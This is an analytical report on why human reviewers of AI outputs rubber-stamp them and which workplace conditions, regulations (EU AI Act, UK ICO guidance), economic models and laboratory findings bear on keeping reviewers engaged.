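# Organisational conditions for engaged human review of AI outputs

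## What rubber-stamping is and which conditions are said to prevent it

In human review of AI outputs, a person must approve, change or reject what an AI system produces, before or after the output takes effect. Organisations use it as a safeguard in fields such as lending, medicine, welfare, policing and hiring. The reviewer usually works through a queue. In a bank, each item might be a loan application with the system's recommendation to grant or refuse it. The reviewer can check the recommendation against the applicant's file before deciding, or can press "approve" without checking, and the bank's records will look much the same either way.

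Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, so that the decision would be the same whether the output was right or wrong. Engagement, its opposite, means examining a case closely enough that the decision depends on whether the output is right. Researchers cannot observe engagement directly, so they infer it from the errors a reviewer catches, the evidence the reviewer opens and the time spent. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It is one of several causes of rubber-stamping that theorists have proposed. A reviewer who distrusts the system may still approve everything because the queue is too long or because objecting brings trouble.

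A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs they catch, and their false objection rate is the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject or change. An engaged reviewer has a higher hit rate than false objection rate. A rubber-stamper scores zero on both. Someone who rejects one output in ten at random scores 10% on both and is no more engaged, because their decisions also don't depend on whether the output is right.

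In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between levels of effective oversight. One level is detecting errors, and a more demanding one is being able to intervene when outputs are wrong while trusting the system where it works well.

Error prevalence, the share of outputs in the review queue that are wrong, is also a property of the queue and not of the reviewer. It depends on the AI system and on which of its outputs the organisation sends for review.

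### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong, an error prevalence of 2%. Reviewer A approves everything, which gives the same results as having no reviewer. A is right 98% of the time but catches none of the errors. Reviewer B reads the files, catches 16 of the 20 errors (a hit rate of 80%) and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 correct outputs (a false objection rate of 5%). B is right in 16 + 931 = 947 cases, or 94.7% of the time, so A has the higher accuracy despite catching no errors.

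Whether B is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B misses 16 fewer errors than A but makes 49 more wrong rejections. Leaving B's salary aside, B is better only if a missed error is more than about three times (49/16) as harmful as a wrong rejection. That condition seems easy to meet when the error is a missed tumour, but may not be when it is a clumsy sentence in a marketing email.

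The same reasoning works for any reviewer. With hit rate h, false objection rate f and error prevalence p, review beats automatic approval only if a missed error costs more than f(1 − p)/(hp) times a wrong rejection. Keep B's two rates fixed and let 200 of the 1,000 outputs be wrong. B now catches 160 errors and wrongly rejects 40 correct outputs, and the threshold drops from about three to a quarter. (The two rates may well move when error prevalence does; a good deal of laboratory work on rare errors is about exactly that.)

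Override rates are no better as a guide. B overrides 65 outputs in the original example, a rate of 6.5%. A reviewer who rejected 65 outputs at random would have the same override rate and catch 1.3 errors on average. When error prevalence rises to 20%, B's override rate also rises to 20%, though B is working the same way as before.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The external auditors found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendation in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and published the paper, takes this as a reason to ask how independent the officers' judgment was, but allows that it may reflect trust in the tool. Even careful B agrees with the system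 93.5% of the time, so one would expect a rate of about 95% both from officers who rubber-stamp with a few exceptions and from attentive officers with a fairly accurate tool. To tell these apart, the auditors would need to know which recommendations were wrong.

### The five conditions

Advice on preventing rubber-stamping often focuses on five features of the reviewer's job, all of which an organisation can change without changing the AI system.

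- Outcome feedback is information that tells the reviewer whether an earlier decision proved right. In lending, this could be news that a borrower has defaulted. It is often one-sided, since an applicant whom the bank refused never gets the chance to repay.
- Real authority is power to override that carries no sanction, extra work or loss of standing heavy enough to deter its use. An override button doesn't provide it if pressing the button means writing a page of justification and pressing "approve" means nothing further.
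- Pacing covers how many cases a reviewer gets per hour, how long a spell of reviewing lasts, and who sets the speed.
- Measuring quality instead of speed means judging reviewers by what they catch and what they wrongly reject. The usual alternative is throughput, the number of cases completed per unit of time, which any computer can count. Quality is harder to measure because someone has to know the right answers. One way round this is the seeded case, a test case with a known answer that the organisation places among the real ones.
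- Case diversity is variation in the reviewer's stream.

People call a stream of outputs varied when it mixes different kinds of case, or when it mixes right and wrong outputs. A reviewer might see five kinds of loan in which every recommendation is correct, or one kind in which a fifth of the recommendations are wrong. An organisation can increase the variety of cases by rotating staff or mixing queues. It can increase the share of wrong outputs by sending reviewers the outputs the system is least sure of, or by seeding. Adding 50 wrong seeded cases to the example's 1,000 outputs would raise error prevalence from 2% to 6.7%. A finding that varied tasks relieve boredom is therefore not evidence that seeding works, or vice versa.

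### What the law and the regulators require

The relevant EU law is the AI Act of 2024, whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Two of its provisions bear on reviewers, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the obligations of deployers (the organisations that use a system). The European Commission publishes the current wording of both.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about design. A high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias). For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border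 control or asylum.

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Of the five conditions, the two articles cover little beyond authority. One could read "support" as including enough time, but neither article sets a caseload or requires outcome feedback, quality measures or a varied stream. The authority they cover also falls short of real authority as defined above, because the articles don't address what may happen to a reviewer who uses it.

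Neither article applies yet. EU legislators postponed both in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that count as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late.

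UK law attaches legal consequences to the absence of engaged review. Article 22A of the UK's data protection regulation, as quoted in *Meaningful human involvement* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must inform that person, let them respond, offer human intervention and let them challenge the decision. A lender whose reviewers rubber-stamp refusals may therefore be making solely automated decisions under the law, even though it believes that people are making them.

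The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter on automated decision-making, sets out what counts as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should review the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Organisations should apply these criteria to every decision about a person and record the reviewer's part in it. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

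That is a demanding standard for reviewers with a busy queue. At five minutes a case, 1,000 outputs take about 83 hours to review. The draft also isn't final. The ICO's consultation on it (ICO, 2026) closed on 29 May, and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

More of the five conditions appear in the ICO's audit toolkit. *Human review* asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources to spend appropriate time on it, to make them independent, and to log every override with the reasons. It also suggests an optional "mystery shopping" exercise, which is close to using seeded cases. The organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

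If the log records only overrides, it would hold 65 entries each for reviewer B and the random rejecter, and someone would have to check the reasons to tell them apart. If reviewers must write reasons only when they disagree, the log also makes overriding more work. Under the toolkit, organisations should also log the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. If this includes approvals, approving and overriding would both require written reasons.

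The ICO made its most explicit statement on penalties in 2019. It wrote in a blog post that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) also quotes the regulator as saying that reviewers must be "confident that they will not be penalised" for overriding a recommendation, and that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree and cannot demonstrate a genuine assessment. Of the official wording discussed here, this comes closest to giving reviewers real authority.

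The EDPS paper is not binding and disclaims any legal interpretation, but it covers the widest range of conditions. It calls for enough time to review, decent working conditions, training that includes examples of the system failing, and freedom from "implicit or explicit consequences" for overriding the system. It says organisations should not use the reviewer as a scapegoat when a system fails. It also recommends regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system, and suggests simulated anomalies to keep them alert. Where volumes are too high to check everything, it accepts reviewing a sample, but warns that harm may occur before anyone reviews the output and that people outside the sample get no protection. British organisations that reviewed only a sample could conflict with the ICO's draft, at least for significant decisions.

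### The evidence behind the requirements

Articles 14 and 26, the ICO's toolkit and its draft chapter cite no research. The impact assessment accompanying the draft guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), draws on surveys and on the ICO's audits of recruitment tools. In one survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and Reviewer A's employer could truthfully tell a surveyor that a person sees every output.

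The EDPS, by contrast, writes that the design of oversight must be "driven by empirical evidence", and cites a fair amount, much of it documenting failure. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, for instance, wrong AI suggestions significantly lowered accuracy. The study is good evidence of automation bias in AI review, but it doesn't show whether feedback or a slower pace would help. Gaube and colleagues, writing after a 2025 research seminar on the subject, concede that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

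As evidence that reviewers need authority, the EDPS relies on an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that either was or was not designed to mitigate bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiment does concern AI review, and it suggests that reviewers pick up on what their employer wants. But as the EDPS describes it, the experiment varied the AI system, not the penalty for overriding it.

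Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, so we cannot tell from this case how much the managers' attitude mattered by itself.

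The case for pacing rests on a 2017 paper on decision aids, particularly in aviation, which argues that time pressure can worsen automation bias. The EDPS supports measuring quality instead of speed with the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Although Robodebt was automated data-matching, checking its notices was comparable to reviewing AI outputs for the staff involved. It illustrates the risk of throughput targets, but no other office used the same system with better targets, so the effect of the targets cannot be isolated.

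Support for feedback and a varied stream of cases comes from airport security. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threat items into baggage X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS credits the technique with preventing complacency and reinforcing learning. Baggage screening is comparable to AI review but differs from it because the screener searches an image without a recommendation to accept or resist. The technique also raises the share of images that show a threat, gives screeners feedback and gives the employer a measure of quality all at once, so any of these could explain better screening.

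## Theories of why a reviewer stops checking

We need an account of how reviewers decide whether to check before we can work out which features of Threat Image Projection might matter, and whether they would also matter for someone reviewing loan recommendations. The simplest account is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that officials who use AI stop catching errors when the burden of questioning the system outweighs the benefit they expect from verifying it, and that productivity targets and hierarchy can make relying on it the rational choice.

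### A model of the decision to check

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a reviewer checks a case when

p × d × (B − k) > c

where

- p is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the output is wrong;
- d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one;
- B is what the reviewer gains from catching an error;
- k is what overriding costs the reviewer personally;
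- c is the cost of checking.

B, k and c are in minutes of the reviewer's time, so B = 60 means that the reviewer would give up an hour to catch an error. Throughout the table, d is 0.8 and B is 60.

| Situation | p | k | Expected gain from a check | c | Does the reviewer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0 | 0.96 | 4 | No |
| More errors in the queue | 0.07 | 0 | 3.36 | 4 | No |
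| More errors and a gentler pace | 0.07 | 0 | 3.36 | 3 | Yes |
| The same, but overriding is costly | 0.07 | 30 | 1.68 | 3 | No |

At the starting point, a check takes four minutes and has a benefit worth about one minute. Neither more errors nor a gentler pace is enough alone to make checking worthwhile, and even both together fail if overriding takes too long. In the third row, the reviewer stops checking once k exceeds about six and a half minutes, well short of 30, so a ten-minute form after each override would stop the checks.

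The reviewer in the first row is responding to their own incentives, not being lazy or confused. The reviewer's B includes only what the reviewer stands to gain, which may be very little even when an error could cost the bank a whole loan.

Each of the five conditions changes at least one term. Real authority lowers k. It may also raise B, because catching an error is worth less if a manager then reinstates the output. Pacing lowers c, because a three-minute check might effectively take four minutes when the reviewer has to make up the time later to meet an hourly quota. Dropping a throughput target also lowers c, while measuring quality raises B. Raising B has little effect when errors are rare, though. With p at 0.02 and c at 4, B would have to exceed 250 minutes for checking to be worthwhile.

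Case diversity raises p if it means more wrong outputs. In the earlier example, the 50 seeded cases raised error prevalence from 2% to 6.7%. That would roughly be the move from the first row to the second, provided the reviewer knows or senses that the seeded cases are there. Mixing different kinds of correct output does not change p and could even raise c, because the reviewer has to keep switching between types of file.

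Outcome feedback can increase or reduce checking. It can raise d by teaching the reviewer what errors look like, and B by showing that a catch prevented some harm. But it also corrects p, upwards or downwards. A reviewer who believes that 10% of outputs are wrong expects a check to be worth 4.8 minutes, and so checks. Accurate feedback that the true figure is 2% would lead them to stop checking. Feedback should therefore increase checking mainly among reviewers who underestimate how often the system fails.

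### What the model leaves out

The model does not include wrong rejections. The careful reviewer in the earlier example wrongly rejected 5% of correct outputs. If each wrong rejection causes ten minutes of trouble, then with p at 0.07 they take up an average of 0.93 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.47 minutes per check. The expected gain falls from 3.36 to 2.89 minutes, just below the three minutes a check takes. Reviewers who fear making wrong rejections may therefore stop checking, even if nobody punishes them for correct ones.

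It also treats p, d and c as fixed, when fatigue and habit change them. The same check feels like more effort in the fourth hour than in the first. Spatola reports that assistance giving people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and that this reliance then made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. If so, d falls with disuse, and a reviewer who has approved by routine for months may not regain that ability when the queue improves.

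Finally, some people check because it is their job, whatever they gain from it. One could add a term for duty to the left-hand side, but conditions at work may affect duty too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A reviewer who can't really override may feel less responsible as well as less rewarded. (The finding concerns what people felt, and doesn't show that they checked less.)

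### Rewarding the part of the job that is easy to count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They answered that most jobs have several parts that compete for the worker's attention. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, may lead them to drill the tested skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

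Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides attention between two activities and whose tiredness depends only on the total. The worker likes working up to a point, so they put in some effort without any incentive. On a fixed wage, they don't mind how they divide their attention and will do as the employer asks. If the employer can measure only one activity and pays a bonus for it, the worker earns more per minute on that activity and gives it all their attention, however small the bonus. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the employer does best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail.

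Cases per hour is the measurable part of a reviewer's work, and scrutiny is the unmeasured part. The theory predicts that throughput targets will make reviewers shift all their attention from scrutiny to speed. More surprisingly, it predicts that removing the target can help even if the organisation doesn't replace it with a quality measure, because people do some careful work unprompted. The prediction of a complete shift assumes that a minute of either activity is equally tiring. Rewarding one activity can help another when each makes the other easier, but speed and scrutiny seem clearly to compete.

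The same logic applies to poor measures of quality. An employer who rewards reviewers for catching errors but ignores wrong rejections should expect too many overrides. If the reward depends on performance on seeded cases, the employer should expect reviewers to look for the kinds of error it knows how to plant.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure ones to another. A bank could pay one person a set rate per form to check that applications are complete, and another a flat salary to judge credit recommendations.

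They also find that employers should never make two workers jointly responsible for a task, since both then bear the risk of an unlucky measurement. That seems to count against the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match. But the model assumes that two people's attention simply adds up, so it leaves out the reason for having a second person, who may see what the first missed.

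The cited evidence comes from quite different work. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentives. These patterns fit the theory, but neither job involves approving someone else's output.

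### Authority on paper and in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In this theory, effective control depends on who has the information. This report uses "real authority" more narrowly for reviewers, to refer to penalties for overriding.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate investigates some possible projects and proposes one, which a superior can overrule. A superior who has learned nothing about the projects does best to approve the proposal, because an alternative picked blindly would probably be worse. They call this rubber-stamping. The subordinate then controls the decision, although the superior keeps formal authority.

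How hard a superior works to become informed about projects depends on how much the information is worth. Let V be the value to the superior of the best project, e the chance that the subordinate has found out what the projects are worth, and α the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also the superior's. An uninformed superior who approves whatever the subordinate proposes can expect αeV, while an informed one gets V, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)V. If the subordinate is fully informed (e = 1) and α = 0.98, that is 2% of V. The term 1 − αe corresponds to p in the checking model.

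Superiors therefore look less when they trust the subordinate, when they have too many subordinates to attend to, and when the decision is urgent. If investigating would delay the decision and they trust the subordinate enough, they approve without looking at all. By the same reasoning, making an AI system more accurate will tend to make even perfectly rational reviewers less engaged. Aghion and Tirole also mention external examiners who first become involved when the finished thesis arrives, and who usually have to accept it. A reviewer who first sees a case when the recommendation is already attached and a deadline is running is in much the same position.

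Their conclusion that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat doesn't carry over to AI review. They reason that subordinates have more reason to find good projects when their manager is too busy to interfere. An AI system doesn't become more accurate because its reviewer is too busy to overrule it, so the firm would lose control without gaining anything in return.

Reviewers are also subordinates, however, and the theory supports giving subordinates authority. In the model, a subordinate's reward for becoming informed shrinks in proportion to the chance that the superior will step in. If a manager is sure to decide half of all cases afresh, the reviewer's reward for reading the file is halved. Giving the reviewer full authority over the decision restores the full reward, but the manager loses control. As a compromise, Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors build a reputation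 for overruling only in important matters.

They offer little systematic evidence for any of this, and say that effective control is hard to measure. For example, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates misses the proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal. Override logs have a similar gap, since a reviewer who expects trouble may not object.

### Jobs that people want to do well

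Economists' models mostly take a worker's liking for the job as given. Work psychologists study where it comes from. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, sort the features of a good job into five groups:

- stimulating: variety of tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve;
- mastery: feedback from the job and from other people, and a clear role;
- autonomous: a say in decisions, timing and methods;
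- relational: social support, work that matters, contact with the people it benefits;
- tolerable: low overload, little conflict between roles or between work and home.

Outcome feedback falls under mastery, authority under autonomy, and case diversity under stimulation. Pacing falls under both autonomy (who sets the speed) and tolerable demands (how fast the work is). Measuring quality doesn't clearly fit any group unless the reviewer sees the results. None of the five conditions corresponds to the relational group. That group suggests that a reviewer who sometimes met loan applicants might read their files more carefully, but nothing in the law or guidance described earlier would prompt an organisation to try this.

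Parker and Knight tested the grouping of job features on 1,107 workers and again on 709. Among 573 people followed over three waves, each group predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through a factor such as finding the work meaningful. In a further study of 108 employees, scores on particular groups correlated with leaders' ratings of performance. None of these studies measured whether people catch errors. A reviewer who approves everything could still enjoy a pleasant, varied job, and a leader who values speed might rate them highly.

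*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) argues that reviewers need motivation as well as understanding and control, and so applies SMART to AI review. Workshop participants who checked every item of an AI's grading found this ineffective and frustrating. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026), a study of university tutors, goes further and calls poor work design itself a failure mode of oversight.

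### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four requirements, and a person must meet all of them:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test.
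- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone overseeing self-driving vehicles may lack it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests.

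According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues' list of requirements covers things that the checking model leaves out, above all self-control. It also explains why improving one condition may achieve nothing, since a reviewer with ample time and full authority still lacks epistemic access if they don't know how the system fails. But the list doesn't specify how much of each requirement is enough, which Sterz and colleagues leave to the context.

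The way an organisation sets up a reviewer's job can discourage checking. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and guard against unfairness may face a conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look less suitable. Having to account for decisions may make a reviewer more attentive, but if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who can't think of a good explanation may let a bad output stand. The checking model represents this as a rise in k.

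Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object to treating an approval step as oversight. They call a person a "gate" if the process produces no decision until that person acts, and a "switch" if the process runs by itself unless that person stops or changes it in time. On this view, oversight means being prepared and able to correct the process from outside, so someone who clicks "approve" by routine is part of the process and is not overseeing it.

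This seems right as a matter of definition, and it explains how an organisation can involve a person in every decision and still have no safeguard. But turning gates into switches wouldn't necessarily make people check more. Someone with a veto window faces the same p, d, B, k and c as someone with an approve button, and can let an output through without clicking anything. Baum and Laux themselves note that watching a process without taking part in it can make it harder to stay attentive.

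Two remedies have been proposed for cases where one person has to fill both roles. Someone independent can look for patterns across many decisions, or the system can show reviewers where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. This comparison comes close to outcome feedback, but it measures the reviewer's judgment against another judgment rather than against what happened.

### Where the theories conflict

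The theories disagree most about whether measuring quality helps. In the checking model, measurement raises B and can only help. Holmstrom and Milgrom think it helps if the measure is good. But measurement could also backfire by crowding out motivation, which happens when reward or surveillance weakens a motive the worker already had. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that the worker's liking for the job stays the same whatever the employer pays.

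Suppose that duty is worth 3.5 minutes per check to a reviewer at the starting point in the table. Adding the expected gain of 0.96 gives 4.46, so the reviewer checks. The employer then introduces a bonus for catches that doubles B to 120 minutes, which adds only 0.96 minutes per check. If the bonus also makes the job feel like piecework and duty falls to 2 minutes, the total is 3.92 and the reviewer stops. Crowding out is most dangerous where errors are rare. At an error prevalence of 7%, the expected gain with the bonus would be 6.72 minutes, and the reviewer would check even with no sense of duty.

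Whether measuring reviewers' performance weakens their motivation to check probably depends on how the organisation uses the measurements. Self-determination theory, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues also use, holds that people are motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. A private report on their seeded cases could make reviewers feel more competent, while publishing the same figures in a league table could make them feel watched. Experiments that pay people for accuracy in reviewing AI advice can test part of this, but separating the two effects would require comparing reviewers who get the same measurements with and without rewards.

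In most economic models of monitoring, closer supervision makes people behave better. Aghion and Tirole find the opposite, and explain that the usual models concern things like tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. The usual models apply when a manager scores reviewers on seeded cases, because the answers are known. But a manager who decides live cases again and substitutes their own view should expect reviewers to put in less effort, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

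Variety causes a smaller problem. SMART treats it as good, while Holmstrom and Milgrom want the tasks within each job to be about equally easy to measure. An organisation can often have both, for instance by rotating a reviewer among kinds of loan whose outcomes it can track equally well. Combining quick data checks with difficult credit judgments would also add variety, but the judgments are likely to suffer if someone is counting the data checks.

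## Laboratory experiments on monitoring machines and searching for rare errors

Much of the advice on preventing rubber-stamping comes from older experiments in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. None of these experiments used present-day AI. Participants watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, searched screens for letters or weapons, or used decision aids that the experimenters had set up to fail. Because the experimenters knew the right answer every time, they could measure hit rates directly. However, most participants were students who had little at stake and left after a few hours.

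### Watching automation that sometimes fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a PC-based flight simulator, over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at a low or high level. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

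After about 20 minutes, people using automation with a constant failure rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation with an alternating rate. The checking model predicts more checking when people expect more failures, but that can't explain this gap, because the alternating automation failed about as often, on average, as the two constant versions taken together. The gap may arise because a changing failure rate stops people from settling on how far to trust the machine.

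When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability varied. So the complacency seems to arise when something else competes for attention, as it does for a hiring manager who checks AI-ranked applications between interviews. Someone who only reviews might be less prone to it, although we can't infer much about a job that lasts years from two hours in a simulator. The cockpit task also differs from AI review because participants had to notice problems the automation had missed without any signal, whereas a loan reviewer has an explicit recommendation to examine.

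Another remedy is to give the work back to the person now and then. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes adaptive automation, a proposal meant to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), tested a version of it in a similar flight simulation. Some participants took over the automated monitoring task for ten minutes partway through, then handed it back, and they caught significantly more automation failures afterwards.

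The nearest equivalent in a bank would be to have reviewers decide some applications from the file alone, without seeing a recommendation. This would vary the kind of work they do without changing how common errors are. But we can't tell why the period of manual work helped. It may have refreshed participants' skill at the task, reminded them how often malfunctions occur, or interrupted a monotonous session.

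People can also practise on an aid's failures before they start using it for real. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training. Verifying a diagnosis required looking at certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it each participant looked at. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training verified more, but still less than they should have. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had verified least, though skipping checks didn't always lead to an error.

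The sample was small (24 people), but the result supports the EDPS's advice that reviewers' training should include examples of the system failing. It also suggests letting reviewers encounter the failures themselves.

### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to search cluttered images and varied the share of images that contained a target. The rarer the targets were, the more often people missed them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that changing prevalence alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. The equivalent in AI review would be reviewers catching 60–70% of errors instead of 90% because the system had improved and errors had become rarer.

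Extremely rare targets may fare worse still. Players of a phone game had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These figures refer to the rarity of each kind of item. A reviewer might therefore be good at catching common errors and still miss a kind that turns up once a year. (Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, or less familiar.)

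A hit rate can fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or because the reviewer wants stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells right from wrong, and the criterion, written c, measures how reluctant they are to object. With hit rate h and false objection rate f,

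d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who objects at random has equal rates and hence a d′ of zero. Here is careful Reviewer B from the earlier example, along with two ways in which B might change:

| Reviewer B | Hit rate | False objection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
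| Reads every file | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Reads every file but wants stronger evidence | 56% | 1% | 2.49 | 1.08 |
| Reads half the files and approves the rest | 40% | 2.5% | 1.71 | 1.11 |

In the second row, B is as good as before at telling right from wrong, yet misses more than twice as many errors.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches with low target prevalence (1–30%, mostly 2–5%) and searches with prevalence of about 50%. Low prevalence raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Rarity therefore seems to make people more reluctant to report a target but to have little effect on their ability to tell whether one is present.

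The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. They still expect almost any new study to find a shift in the same direction. Neither professional expertise nor a time limit reliably changed the size of the shift. The finding on time limits is weak evidence about pacing, because experiments with tight limits often use simpler displays.

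Reluctance to object can be the right choice. If 2% of outputs contain errors, moving from the first row to the second means B catches about five fewer errors per 1,000 outputs and makes 39 fewer wrong rejections. That is an improvement unless a missed error is more than about eight times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

A higher criterion also doesn't always mean that the person examined the case and decided to let it go. One leading account of the effect has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long they search before giving up. Giving up sooner means less engagement, but it can reduce both hits and false alarms and so look like reluctance to call something a target. Habit may contribute too, if someone who has pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row presses it again before thinking.

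The third row of the table shows how the two measures can mislead. B examines half the files as well as ever and approves the other half unread, but the formulas give B a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on sustained attention, make the same point about laboratory participants who look away or daydream for part of a session. An organisation that knew only B's hit rate and false objection rate might send B for retraining when it should ask why B skips half the files. Records of which files B opened would help to distinguish skipped files from a reduced ability to spot errors.

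### When feedback makes people object less

Feedback after every decision seems to make the low-prevalence effect worse, although outcome feedback is supposed to help reviewers. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in experiments with such feedback than in experiments without any feedback. The estimate is imprecise (interval 0.08 to 1.86), and it comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

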